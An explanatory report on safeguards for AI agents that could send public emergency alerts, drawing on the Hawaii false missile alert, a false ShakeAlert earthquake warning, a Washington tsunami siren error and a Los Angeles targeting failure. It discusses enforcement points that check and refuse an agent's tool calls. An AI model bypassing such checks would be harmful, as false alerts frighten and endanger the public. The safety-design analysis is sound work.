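# Authorization controls for AI agents that can issue public alerts

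## How a public alert is sent, and where an AI agent could act

A public warning system lets a government tell people in a particular place that they are in danger and what to do. In the United States the main one is the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), a gateway that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs. IPAWS takes one message from an authorized public body and passes it within seconds to broadcasters, mobile phone networks, weather radios and internet services. People do not have to sign up for these messages, and once a phone has displayed one, the sender cannot take it back.

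An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools that change things outside itself. Officials write and send alerts with ordinary commercial software, which an agent could in principle also operate. An erroneous alert from the agent could then reach millions of phones before any official had read it. A safeguard against such errors could also do harm by delaying a warning that people needed.

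The same problem exists outside the United States. Britain has its Emergency Alerts service, and many EU countries use cell broadcast, in which phone masts transmit one message to every handset in range. The problem also extends beyond disaster alerts to announcements such as a health agency's notice that a medicine is unsafe or an official statement that moves a market, because people act on them before a correction can arrive.

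### From a riverbank to a phone

Suppose a river is about to top its levee in an imaginary county. The fire captain in command at the scene radios the county's emergency operations center and asks it to tell everyone below the levee to leave. The captain cannot send the alert in this county because that power belongs to an alerting authority, a public body entitled to warn the public in its area. More than 1,600 alerting authorities use the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), according to FEMA's *Alerting Authorities*. The Congressional Research Service primer *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026) notes that a county without access has to ask a state official to send the alert, which delays it. The primer also cites a 2020 finding that local authorities with access covered 70 percent of the population.

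Someone at the authority decides whether the flood warrants an alert. If it does, the work passes to the alert originator, whom FEMA defines as "an individual person at the keyboard/screen" who composes and issues the message. The originator logs in to origination software, the program used to write, target and submit alerts. The originator picks a code for the type of event, rates its severity, urgency and certainty, draws the target area on a map, and writes two versions of the text, one of up to 90 characters and one of up to 360. FEMA's *IS-247.C Course Summary* reserves the hazardous-weather codes for the National Weather Service, so the county cannot choose a flood-warning code and must use another, perhaps one for an evacuation. The course gives an example of the style: "Sunbelt Gov: FLOODING on Route 2 exit 1. Road blocked. Use I-85."

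The next step is review, in which the originator goes through a checklist and "obtains approvals, if applicable", according to FEMA's *Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS) Process Map Playbook* (2023). Approval requirements can therefore vary. One county may require the emergency manager to approve every alert, while its neighbor lets whoever is on shift send alerts alone. Either way, the final step is simple. In one vendor's product, documented in Genasys' *Creating and Issuing an IPAWS Alert*, the user presses a Play button.

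IPAWS then confirms that the message comes from a recognized sender and follows the required format. It does not verify the event itself, so a correctly formatted alert about a nonexistent flood will pass if a recognized authority submits it.

The alert takes two main routes from the gateway. One is the Emergency Alert System (EAS), which serves radio and television. Station equipment collects the alert from IPAWS over the internet, or picks it up from another station's broadcast, and compares its codes with those the station has chosen to carry. Stations can choose whether to carry state and local alerts, and most do. EAS targets alerts using codes for states, counties and parts of counties rather than shapes drawn on a map, so a warning meant for one low-lying neighborhood may interrupt programs across the whole county.

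The other route, Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA), targets areas far more precisely. Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules, restated in *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), require phone carriers to deliver an alert to the entire target area and no more than a tenth of a mile beyond it. Newer phones make this possible by comparing their location with the target area in the message and not showing the alert if they are outside it. Older phones, and phones with location services off, can display an alert meant for somewhere else. Many carriers also repeat the alert for people who enter the area later. In 2021 letters to the FCC, AT&T said it repeats alerts every 60 seconds, and Verizon said it repeats them once, after one minute.

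### The fields of an alert

Every alert that enters IPAWS is a file in the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), a machine-readable format that warning services around the world share. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), the standard that defines it, divides a message into labeled fields. Five of them matter most for controlling an agent.

| Field | What it may contain | What it does |
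|---|---|---|
| Status | Actual, Exercise, Test (also System, Draft) | "Actual" calls on all targeted recipients to act; "Exercise" concerns only the designated participants; all recipients disregard "Test" |
| Message type | Alert, Update, Cancel (also Ack, Error) | "Alert" opens a new matter; "Update" replaces an earlier message that it names; "Cancel" withdraws one |
| Event | Free text, with an optional code | Gives the kind of emergency; broadcasters' equipment filters on the code |
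| Area | A description, with polygons, circles or geographic codes | Sets the target; several shapes add up to one larger area |
| Expiry | A date and time (optional) | Ends the alert; without it, each receiving system follows its own policy |

The status field can mark an alert as "Test", but it does not reliably separate practice alerts from real ones. FEMA requires every authority to send a practice alert each month in a closed copy of the system, and an authority that misses three months in a row loses access to the live system. The practice alert must be marked "Actual", because the simulated feeds do not show messages with any other status. It is harmless only because it is sent to the closed system. A program that screens an AI agent's alerts would therefore also need to check which system each alert is being sent to.

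Shapes in the area field add together, so an extra polygon can enlarge the target area but cannot remove a part drawn by mistake. If an agent noticed it had drawn the wrong neighborhood and added the right one, the alert would go to both.

The cancel button in origination software instructs equipment to stop distributing an alert. It sends nothing to people who have already read the alert, so telling them about the cancellation requires writing a new message.

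### False alerts and missed alerts

A false alert is one that an authority sends when there is no threat, or sends to people the threat does not affect. The best-known American case is the missile warning that Hawaii sent by mistake in 2018. A warning is not always false when the predicted event does not happen. FEMA's course limits alerts to events that officials have observed or that are at least as likely as not, so a county that orders an evacuation before a probable flood has followed the guidance even if the levee holds.

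A missed alert is a needed alert that an authority never sends or that arrives too late to act on. They are harder to count because they leave no message behind, but many are documented. State and local officials in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama did not use EAS before Hurricane Katrina made landfall in 2005, a failure that helped lead to the creation of IPAWS. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, which killed 31 people, some areas received little or no warning, as Aoun Angueira reported in *Watch Duty, the fire tracking app used by millions* (2026). That week, more than 2.5 million people turned to Watch Duty, a nonprofit app whose staff and volunteers vet reports from emergency radio and other sources.

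*Emergency Alerting* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that fewer than a fifth of state, territorial and local authorities with access to IPAWS had ever sent a WEA message by October 2019. Some may have had nothing to warn about, but officials from many authorities told the auditors that they hesitated to send WEA messages because they could not target them accurately. Fear of sending false alerts kept some authorities from sending messages, and some of those messages may have been needed.

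Every control on sending reduces unwarranted alerts but risks blocking or delaying warranted ones, because no control can perfectly tell them apart. That risk varies a great deal. Software can instantly compare a target area with the county boundary and will rarely stop a good alert. Finding a second official at three in the morning may take too long when a river is flooding. The FCC has also relaxed a control. At the request of the US Geological Survey, it let carriers skip precise targeting for earthquake early warnings, where people have only seconds to act and a message that reaches the next town does little damage.

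### Four roles for an agent

A language model only produces text, so it acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for a program to do something. In the flood, an agent might first call a tool to read the river gauge. The program around the model would run the request and return the water level, which the model would use to choose its next call. If one of the tools submits alerts, a call to it would contain the CAP fields. IPAWS already suits this arrangement because origination software communicates with the gateway through structured requests and responses. FEMA's *IPAWS-OPEN Interface Design Guide* (2024) sets out their format.

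Another program carries out each of the model's tool calls, so a call can be stopped before it runs. An enforcement point is software outside the model that checks every tool call and can refuse it. The check includes authentication, which establishes who is making the request, and authorization, which decides whether that party may take the specific action requested. An agent working inside the logged-in session of an alert originator, such as a county, could be authenticated as the originator itself, so authorization deserves separate treatment.

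How much an enforcement point has to do depends on the agent's job. A monitoring agent reads gauges, forecasts and emergency calls, and tells the duty officer when something looks wrong. A drafting agent writes text that a person edits and enters. An agent could also prepare a complete alert, with code, target area, expiry and text, for an official to approve, or it could send the alert itself. The person's job changes most when the agent goes from drafting text to preparing the complete alert. In a flood, for example, the official no longer has to work out where the water will go in order to draw the target area, and only has to decide whether the agent's target area is plausible.

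### What is in use in 2026

At least one related emergency service already uses AI for monitoring. Seattle's fire department has used it on all its 911 medical calls since December 2023, as Constantin reported in *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (2026). For emergency managers, *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (Texas A&M Stories, 2026) describes a system under development that filters and sorts disaster and weather reports.

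AI is also used for drafting, often unofficially. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reported that most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but that experts think its use is probably pervasive in state and local departments. In October 2026, a county manager on the Gulf Coast published an incorrect graphic of a hurricane's wind threat that a chatbot had made. The National Weather Service officially uses AI to translate warnings, though the source cited here, Watts's *NOAA Bets on AI to Translate Weather Warnings* (2026), is an opinion blog's summary of a study. FEMA's Message Design Dashboard automatically drafts alerts from an originator's answers, using a database of expert-vetted wording, but FEMA does not describe it as a language model.

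In these accounts, using AI to prepare a complete alert is still only a proposal. Bittle counts hundreds of companies that market AI tools to emergency managers, with public communication among the areas of greatest interest. But he describes no agency where a model fills in the whole form and an official approves it, and none of the accounts describes an agent that submits alerts to IPAWS on its own. This is weak evidence that neither practice exists, because Seattle's system ran for two and a half years without public disclosure, and staff who use chatbots against the rules have little reason to announce it.

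AI-generated warnings already reach the public outside official channels. *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts* (Leh, 2026) reports that police in Waco, Texas, cautioned residents about these alerts in July 2026, after one reported the shooting of an officer when the event was a training exercise. CAP has a status value for exercises, but it helps only if the source of the information uses CAP.

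Some proposals would keep AI out of the decision to issue an alert. In *Voluntary public alerting is on the rise*, Christian suggests that assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude pass official CAP alerts to users in the affected area, without deciding when to warn or changing the substance of the message. Such an assistant could still fail to deliver an alert, but it would have no authority to originate one.

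Sending alerts automatically without a language model is an older idea. The CAP standard describes a hypothetical beach where a network of sensors detects a tsunami, sounds the sirens and sends a summary to regional and national alerting networks, all without human involvement. Engineers can approve such a system in advance because a fixed rule determines which sensor readings set off which sirens. An agent that chooses the event, area and wording afresh for each alert has no such rule to approve, so either each alert has to be checked or the agent's permissions have to be narrow enough to make its choices predictable.

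## The false missile alert in Hawaii, 2018

On January 13, 2018, an officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false alert warning the entire state that a ballistic missile was on its way. The officer had authority to send alerts and used the agency's origination software in the ordinary way. No other person or program had to approve the message before it went out. Federal and state investigators later reconstructed the morning almost minute by minute, and their timeline can be used to examine whether each proposed safeguard would have stopped this alert.

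### From a drill to a live alert

North Korea launched 15 ballistic missiles in 2017, and Hawaii became the first state to prepare its own public warning of a missile attack. Major General Joe Logan, the agency's director, told a Senate field hearing in Honolulu that a missile would take about 20 minutes to arrive, and that the military would need about five of those minutes to work out where it was heading (Senate Commerce Committee, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, 2025). Because there would be so little time, the agency built the warning before planning how to respond to an attack.

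In drills, a staff member would phone the watch center posing as US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real launch. The officers on duty then worked through a checklist. They only pretended to sound the sirens, but they sent a test message that was supposed to go no further than FEMA's gateway. The state's investigator, Oliveira, reported 26 successful drills in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (2018). These successes showed little about the drill's safety, because the software let a single officer send the live message at any time.

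The FCC first described the morning's events in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (2018), remarks by Wiley, one of its attorneys. The midnight shift had already run the drill once without incident. Its supervisor then decided to run it again, without warning, for the incoming day shift, because a shift change would be a difficult time to respond to an attack. At the 8:00 a.m. handover, the midnight supervisor mentioned the plan to the day supervisor, who thought the drill was for the officers going home and so was not in place to oversee the day shift when it began.

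At 8:05 the midnight supervisor phoned the watch center and played a recording, which three officers heard over a speakerphone. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise". In between, it used wording from the script for a real alert, including the sentence "this is not a drill". The officer at the alerting terminal later wrote of hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise".

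At 8:07 that officer opened a drop-down menu listing live and test templates together, and chose the live missile alert. A confirmation prompt appeared with the text "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked yes, and phones across Hawaii displayed "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

At 8:08 the officer's phone sounded the alert tone, the first sign to anyone in the watch center that the message had reached the public. By 8:09 Logan had told the governor that the alert was false, and at 8:10 he told Pacific Command, which already knew, that there had been no launch.

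The agency cancelled the alert at 8:12. Oliveira, whose times differ from the FCC's by about a minute, records that when a colleague told the officer to send the cancellation, the officer sat without responding until another colleague took over the mouse. The cancellation stopped further delivery of the alert but sent no message to the public.

Staff spent the next quarter of an hour contacting county agencies and broadcasters while calls from the public jammed their lines. At 8:20 the agency posted on social media that there was no threat. Governor David Ige reposted the notice at 8:24 and later attributed his delay to not knowing his Twitter password. At 8:27 staff met to discuss sending a correction through EAS and WEA, the systems that had carried the alert. The correction went out at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert and about 36 minutes after the agency's director learned it was false.

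### What those minutes were like

Hawaii had about 1.4 million residents and nearly 200,000 visitors that day. Chris Leonard, who runs five radio stations on Hawaii Island, testified to the Senate Commerce Committee that he heard the alert on his stations while driving to work and saw the cars ahead of him pull off the road. At his studio, he took calls from frightened listeners but had no official information to give them. Representative Colleen Hanabusa recalled the image of a father lowering his child into a storm drain.

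The alert also jammed the phone networks that officials needed to correct it. Logan was at a military base across town, and after one early call to the watch center he could not get through again. He handled about 37 calls, texts and emails, and stayed where he was for 10 or 12 minutes because he could not drive and use two phones at once. Many calls to 911 failed. Government staff can use services that give their calls priority on a congested network, but no agency employee reported using them, according to *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), a trade summary republished by NPSTC, a federation of public safety organizations.

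Rear Admiral Patrick Piercey of Pacific Command (PACOM) testified that a military duty officer saw the text message and set off the sirens at Joint Base Pearl Harbor-Hickam and at a naval communications station. Procedure required the officer to confirm the threat with a second duty officer first, because the warning had not come through military channels, but the officer did not do so. Hanabusa said that workers fled the base and that a television banner reading "PACOM confirms" made the threat more believable. The sirens and the banner could have seemed to confirm the alert, but neither was independent of the original mistake.

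### A sincere mistake

The FCC's investigation indicated that the officer had mistaken the drill for an attack and chosen the live alert on purpose, MPR News (2018) reported on the day of Wiley's remarks. The best-known account is still that someone clicked the wrong item. Ige said at first that an employee had "pushed the wrong button", according to a later Washington Examiner article. This was easy to believe because, by Oliveira's description, the two choices on the menu were "Test missile alert" and "Missile alert".

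Most of the evidence for this comes from the officer, who refused to speak to the FCC. Wiley had only the officer's written statement, relayed by the agency, and said the investigators could not fully judge whether it was credible. He noted that the officer had correctly remembered the words "this is not a drill". By April the FCC had dropped this reservation, and its final report said that the employee "believed that the missile threat was real", as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

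The officer, whom the agency fired, later told reporters the same thing, saying he had been "100 percent sure that it was real", according to 6abc's *Worker who sent Hawaii missile alert* (2018). He also said that someone had picked up a phone receiver and interrupted the loudspeaker message, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *'Button pusher' feels 'pretty guilty, devastated' over false missile alert*. That is hard to reconcile with Oliveira's finding that everyone else on the shift clearly heard "exercise" at both the beginning and the end. The recording cannot show what one listener heard, and the state released only a heavily redacted 24-second version, as the Associated Press reported in *Hawaii Releases Redacted Recording of Missile Alert Drill* (2018).

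Two details in Oliveira's report make an honest mistake more plausible. Before sending the alert, the officer waited for a colleague to announce that the sirens were on. The colleague was acting out the drill, but the announcement could have sounded like confirmation of a real threat to someone who had missed the word "exercise". Colleagues also told Oliveira that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. If they were right, the agency had given sole control of a statewide alert to someone with a history of making this error.

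The choice of safeguards depends heavily on whether the officer slipped or was sincerely mistaken. A clearer menu can catch a slip, because the person did not intend the action. But the Hawaii officer meant to send the alert, and would have continued no matter how many confirmation prompts appeared. An AI agent that misread a drill message would do the same, because the same mistaken model would respond to the prompts.

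### Which safeguards would have stopped the officer

#### A more specific prompt

The software's question was the same for test and live alerts, and it did not show the message again before sending. Oliveira recommended wording that names the action, such as asking whether the user wants to send a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". Someone who had meant to pick the test template might well notice the mistake. The Hawaii officer would have read an accurate description of what they wanted to do, and would probably have clicked yes. (Research on how people respond to such prompts comes in a later section.)

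#### Separate test and live systems

Wiley found that Hawaii's staff sent tests and live alerts from the same screen with the same login. Other agencies commonly used a separate login page or application for each, with colors or watermarks to tell them apart. These measures also work mainly against slips, because an officer who believed the missile was real would have looked for the live system.

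Separation could have stopped this officer only if the terminal used for the drill had been unable to send live alerts. Oliveira recommended something close to this, a practice computer for simulations. A practice computer would be awkward to use in surprise drills, because the officers on duty must be able to send a real warning if an attack begins. An agency could give one officer the practice computer and leave another at the live terminal, but the first officer would then know it was a drill.

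#### A second approver

The case for a second approver is much stronger. The FCC's McGinnis argued in the written statement *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018) that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, because the sender was the only person in the watch center who thought the threat was real. The evidence supports her. Everyone who could plausibly have been asked to approve the alert had heard the word "exercise", and even the absent day supervisor knew a drill was planned.

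This depended on the recording containing the word "exercise". If the midnight supervisor had left it out, all three officers would have heard a convincing report of an attack, and a second approver might have agreed with the first. That would have been a shared-cause error, in which two checkers make the same mistake because they rely on the same faulty input.

The duty officer could set off the military sirens alone because nothing physically enforced the existing rule requiring a second person. Oliveira proposed that Hawaii's software require a supervisor's password before sending an alert, which would have made such a rule much harder to skip. But it would also have made a genuine warning depend on finding the supervisor, who was not in place that morning. According to the agency's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018), a real attack would leave 12 to 15 minutes to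 warn the public. Getting approval from a colleague in the same room would take far less of that time than finding a supervisor.

#### Confirmation from another source

Hawaii could not detect missiles itself, so its officers relied on what others told them. Admiral Harry Harris, the head of Pacific Command, said in written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee that in a real launch, FEMA would notify the state and Pacific Command would separately confirm the launch to it. On January 13 the officer had heard only from the caller posing as Pacific Command.

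The agency's checklist did not require confirmation from both Pacific Command and FEMA before an alert was sent. According to Oliveira, the sirens and then the alert came directly after the Pacific Command call, and contacting FEMA was step nine. If the officer had needed to hear from FEMA first, the drill could not have produced a live alert, even if the officer sincerely believed the attack was real. In a real attack, this check could delay the alert by minutes if one of the two channels failed, which may be why the agency did not require it.

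#### Better-run drills

Wiley noted that the day shift ran the drill without a supervisor, and that other emergency agencies told the FCC they would not tolerate this. A supervisor beside the terminal might have seen the officer choose the live template, but would have had only moments to object. Earlier supervision would have helped more, because someone could have checked the recording and made sure both shifts understood the plan.

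The recording was the most direct cause of the false belief. It included the phrase "This is not a drill," which is useful only if it is never said during drills. Wiley said that the midnight supervisor had departed from the drill's script by including it. Oliveira's account is less clear-cut. He found that the supervisor had recorded a notification script from the agency's checklist manual, and he recommended removing the phrase from practice drills. If the manual was at fault, other shifts could have made the same mistake.

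#### A prepared correction

A correction written in advance could have considerably shortened the time people spent in fear, though it would not have stopped the officer from sending the alert. The agency had never planned for a false alert, and its checklist had no step for telling the public that a warning was wrong. The FCC's timeline shows how long the agency took to improvise a correction.

| Time | Minutes | What the agency was doing |
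|---|---|---|
| 8:07 to 8:12 | 5 | Discovering the error and cancelling the alert |
| 8:12 to 8:27 | 15 | Contacting counties and broadcasters; posting on social media |
| 8:27 to 8:31 | 4 | Discussing a correction and consulting FEMA |
| 8:31 to 8:45 | 14 | Writing and issuing the correction |

The call to FEMA accounts for only a few of the 38 minutes it took to issue a correction, though people often blame it for the delay. On the day of the alert, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) said it had issued the correction after getting FEMA's authorization, but it did not need authorization (Congressional Research Service, 2018). Staff reached FEMA on the second attempt and took 45 seconds to settle which event code to use. Far more time passed before anyone discussed sending a correction through the alerting systems, and then between logging in and sending it. Neither Wiley nor Oliveira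 explains why that final step took 14 minutes.

Oliveira found that the agency's planning staff had already identified the need for an "all clear" message. He concluded that the official correction would not have been delayed if the agency had developed the message in the preceding two months. No one had added it, even after three formal exercises in December.

Discussing the FEMA call, Senator Brian Schatz told Logan that even if a rule had required FEMA's clearance, somebody should have broken it to let people know they were not about to die. Agencies may not want their staff to think that way, but alerts and corrections do carry different risks. A mistaken missile alert can terrify a whole state, while waiting for permission to correct it prolongs the harm. An approval rule that suits alerts could therefore be a bad fit for corrections.

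### What Hawaii and the FCC changed

On the day of the alert, the agency suspended drills, introduced a two-person rule for tests and missile warnings, and set up a cancellation command that staff could trigger within seconds. By the end of the month, it had written a template for correcting false alerts, required that supervisors get advance notice of drills, and asked its software vendor to separate testing from live alerting more clearly.

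Logan testified in April that live and test alerts now had different colors in the software, but that the agency was still working with the vendor on an extra authentication step. He said the step would add complexity and that the agency would use it only for very specific alerts, such as missile warnings.

The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, published on April 10, 2018, concluded that neither the alert nor the 38-minute delay would have occurred if Hawaii had put reasonable safeguards in place. Its recommendations, which NPSTC quotes in full, advise emergency agencies across the country to require more than one credentialed person to validate a missile alert, any other high-impact alert affecting a large share of the population, and every test. They do not call for a second person on every local warning, so a county facing a flood could still let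 one officer send an alert.

The FCC recommended that agencies hold drills in a closed system, have a supervisor approve and oversee them, think carefully before running them without notice, and limit which employees can write or change a drill message. Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (2018) reported that the FCC also wanted the language of real emergencies to differ clearly from that of tests. These measures aim to prevent the kind of false belief the officer had, that a drill was a real emergency. The FCC also told agencies to write a plan for responding to a false alert, including how they would use social media, and to arrange backup ways of reaching key officials when phone lines are congested.

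Schatz wanted to go further and take missile warnings away from the states. His bill would have given the federal government primary responsibility for them, on the grounds that the military would know about a launch first. Piercey replied that existing agencies already had the job, and that the military did not have the technical means to send such an alert directly, though he could imagine building them. Under Schatz's approach, an officer in Honolulu could have misunderstood the same recording without being able to alarm the state. (Congress did later legislate on missile warnings, as a later section describes.)

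FCC Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel also testified at the hearing that the agency had no system for reporting false alerts, and that she had learned of others, in Iowa and California, from the news. Later that year the FCC adopted a reporting requirement (Federal Register, 2018). According to NPSTC's *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability of Emergency Alerts*, EAS participants, such as broadcasters, must notify the FCC within 24 hours of learning that they have transmitted a false alert. The requirement applies to the stations that carry an alert rather than the authority that sent it, so a false alert sent only to phones could still go unreported.

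## False alerts from bad data, lost targeting and stolen access

A second approver would probably have stopped Hawaii's false missile alert, but might well have missed the causes of some other false alerts. An alert depends on data about the hazard, a person who reads that data correctly, software that delivers the message and its target area to the public, and security that keeps unauthorized people out of the equipment. An error can enter at any of these points. An approver reviews the alert only once, so approval cannot catch errors that enter later, and it can catch earlier ones only if the approver can see evidence of them.

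### An earthquake that never happened

On the morning of December 4, 2025, phones in Nevada and northern California displayed a warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. No earthquake had occurred. The warning came from ShakeAlert, a system of seismometers and software that the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs. ShakeAlert detects an earthquake in its first seconds and warns people farther away before the shaking reaches them. No human approves the warnings because they must go out quickly, as a later section explains.

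ShakeAlert's automatic summary (2025) puts the first message at 8:07:09 a.m. It forecast moderate shaking in Carson City about seven seconds later and light shaking in Reno after about 12. WEA carried the warning to the area where people would have felt at least light shaking. People in the San Francisco Bay Area also received it through the MyShake app and other services, according to SFist's *That 5.9M Earthquake Warning Out of Nevada* (2025). At 8:45 the USGS apologized on social media and confirmed that there had been no earthquake.

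KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* reported that officials said that day that at least four stations had detected ground motion. But USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) later traced the alert to five stations near the California-Nevada border, only one of which seems to have recorded any real vibration. Three stations produced false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the centers that process ShakeAlert's data. Another had a malfunctioning seismometer. The last was in a city and picked up local noise, which is common for urban stations but rarely strong enough to matter.

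ShakeAlert's software had safeguards against such false signals. The USGS concluded that they "proved insufficient" but did not describe them. The software probably gave too much weight to agreement among the stations. The three with faulty communications were not independent, so their agreement looks like an error with a shared cause. Counting them as a single source would have left three sources instead of five, though that might still have been enough to trigger an alert.

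Simply requiring more stations would seriously delay warnings of real earthquakes. When a real earthquake of about the same size struck the region in December 2024, the final message used data from 31 stations, according to ShakeAlert (2024), but it came 36.5 seconds after the earthquake began, about 20 seconds after the first message. The first message had given Carson City roughly two seconds' notice, Reno six and South Lake Tahoe eight. If ShakeAlert had waited for all 31 stations, the shaking would have reached all three places before the warning.

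An AI agent deciding whether to pass on the false alert would have seen a magnitude, a location and the predicted shaking in each city, all in the usual format. It might have noticed that five stations was a small number, but it could not have known from the message that three of them were faulty in the same way. Checking the news could have misled it further, because the television station KTVU reported the earthquake based on the alert. Nearby seismometers that recorded nothing would have been better evidence. Software with access to their data could compare it with the alert almost instantly, but a person could not do so in seven seconds.

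Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that this was the system's first "through and through" false alert, meaning there was no earthquake. The MyShake team has counted more than 170 real alerts since 2019. A new safeguard therefore has to stop a very rare error without delaying the correct alerts, which are much more common.

### A tsunami warning for somewhere else

On November 29, 2026, Washington State sounded its tsunami sirens after an earthquake that posed no danger to its coast. The magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck near Alaska's Aleutian Islands at 7:08 p.m. Pacific time. Six minutes later, the National Tsunami Warning Center, a federal office in Palmer, Alaska, issued its first bulletin. The warning area did not include Washington, and the bulletin described the danger to other Pacific coasts as still under evaluation, according to The Sequim Post's *False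 Tsunami Alarm Exposes Gap in Washington's Emergency Warning Procedures* (2026). Staff at the state's Alert and Warning Center nevertheless activated all 121 coastal sirens.

The sirens' standard recording attributes the warning to the National Weather Service, which had issued none for Washington. People drove toward high ground in the dark. Matt Lessnau, a council member in the coastal town of Ilwaco, heard reports of gridlock and minor collisions and said the mistake had put lives at risk, according to OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026). KIRO 7's *Grays Harbor County says tsunami sirens sounded in error* (2026) reported that the county's 911 center received more than 900 calls.

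Local officials could do little at first. Clallam County's emergency managers learned of the activation when they heard the sirens. Pacific County officials tried to find out more about the threat, and later explained that "there was no information to gather" because there was no threat. Clallam County's sheriff posted an all-clear at 8:23, more than an hour after the federal bulletin. Although the state had a procedure for sounding the sirens, it had no procedure for telling people that they had sounded by mistake.

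It also had a form of two-person check. Karina Shagren, a spokesperson for the state's military department, told The Sequim Post that at least two people on duty should review each bulletin together before deciding. On December 7 the state was still reviewing whether staff had done so. It had temporarily changed its procedures but had not finished its after-action review. Shagren told reporters that well-meaning staff "saw the warning and activated the sirens before fully understanding the warning".

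The right remedy depends on what the review finds. If one person acted alone, the state needs a check that staff cannot skip. If two people misread the bulletin together, a third reader might well misread it for the same reason.

Haste was probably part of the problem. Shagren said that the center's top priority in a tsunami warning is to sound the sirens, to give people as much time as possible to escape. This makes sense for an earthquake just offshore. But the state's analysis of a magnitude 9.2 earthquake near Kodiak Island, Alaska, found that the first waves would take more than three hours to reach towns such as Westport and Long Beach. After an earthquake in the Aleutians, staff could have phoned Palmer or waited for the next bulletin without much reducing the time people had to escape.

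An AI agent in the center would have received the same bulletin, which listed the warning areas, and a capable model would probably have noticed that Washington was missing. But it could also have sounded the sirens as a precaution, because the bulletin had not yet ruled out danger elsewhere. A fixed rule would be more dependable here than a human's or an AI's reading of the bulletin. Washington's policy is to sound the sirens only in areas under a tsunami warning, unless a local jurisdiction asks for them at a lower alert level. An enforcement point could apply that policy by refusing a siren command for any area that the current bulletin does not list.

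That rule would add almost no delay. Its main risk is that the bulletin could be wrong or late, which matters most when an earthquake is close. Local and tribal officials can already activate sirens, so they could still act even when the state's agent could not.

### An evacuation warning that lost its target

Los Angeles County officials were right to send an evacuation warning about the Kenneth Fire and chose the right area, but the alert went to the whole county, which has about 10 million people. The county sent it at 3:56 p.m. on January 9, 2025, two days into the Los Angeles fires. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that it was meant only for San Fernando Valley residents who faced an evacuation warning.

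The people who handled the Kenneth Fire alert appear to have done their jobs. Commanders in the field identify the zones in danger on a standard map, and county staff posted with them pass the request to the alerting team. The team then selects the same zones in its alert origination software, made by Genasys. The county adopted these zones partly because drawing target areas by hand was slow and error-prone. A second approver would have seen the correct zones and had no reason to reject the alert.

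Accounts differ on what happened next. In an April letter to Congressman Robert Garcia, Los Angeles County (2025) said that Genasys had traced the error to version 2 of its user interface but could not reproduce it. The county knew of nothing unusual on the screen while staff wrote and sent the alert. Staff discovered the problem only after the public had received the alert.

Garcia's congressional report, published in May, identified a software failure as the cause. According to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025), the report found that the polygon marking the evacuation area never reached the IPAWS channel for phones, and that the software did not warn anyone the polygon was missing. Genasys had told investigators it believed a network disruption was responsible.

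Genasys said in a statement that "this wasn't a software failure" but a breakdown in connectivity and system redundancy. According to the company, a local network problem had interfered with the transfer to IPAWS, and the alert had reached the right area through every other channel.

These accounts of who was to blame are compatible. A network fault could have removed the polygon, and the software could then have sent the alert without it. The missing target area seems to have turned a local alert into a county-wide one. Because networks often lose data, especially during disasters, origination software should block any alert that has lost its target area and show the originator why.

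The exact cause still matters because it determines whether the repair will work. Genasys could not reproduce the error, so it could not show directly that its changes would prevent it. Garcia's report suggested that the McChrystal Group, the consultants reviewing the county's response to the fires, look further into the company's explanation, but the group's final report left the incident out. When asked why, the county said Garcia's report had already addressed it, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*.

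The main safeguard the county describes is a message warning the user that an alert is about to go to the entire county. Unlike a clearer prompt in Hawaii, this warning would have contradicted what the originator wanted and given them good reason to stop. But it works only if the software generates it from the data that will leave the system. If the software checks the originator's map and the polygon disappears afterwards, the warning will not appear. Genasys says that within 48 hours it also added checks that the targeting data agrees across channels before an alert goes out.

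An AI agent operating the same software would have had the correct zones in its draft, and probably a confirmation that the alert had gone through, so rereading the draft would not have revealed the error. To find it, the agent would have had to retrieve the alert that IPAWS received and compare its target with the one officials had approved. Outside services already track active alerts, and the county consulted one run by PBS during the fires. A program watching such a feed might have cancelled the alert faster than the county's staff, who took 2 minutes and 47 seconds, but it would still have been too late to keep the message off most phones.

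Comparing the two versions before release is therefore better. An enforcement point that checks only the agent's tool call will approve it, because the target area is still correct at that stage. Either the enforcement point also needs to check the finished CAP file, as close as possible to the gateway, or the gateway needs to reject a file that has lost its target.

An alert's wording can provide some protection when the targeting fails. Garcia's report found the original message vague about which places it concerned. The county had said in its letter a month earlier that its alerts identify locations with a description, a link to a web page with a map, or both. A link helps only people who open it. If the text names the neighborhood, someone 40 miles away can tell that the order doesn't apply to them.

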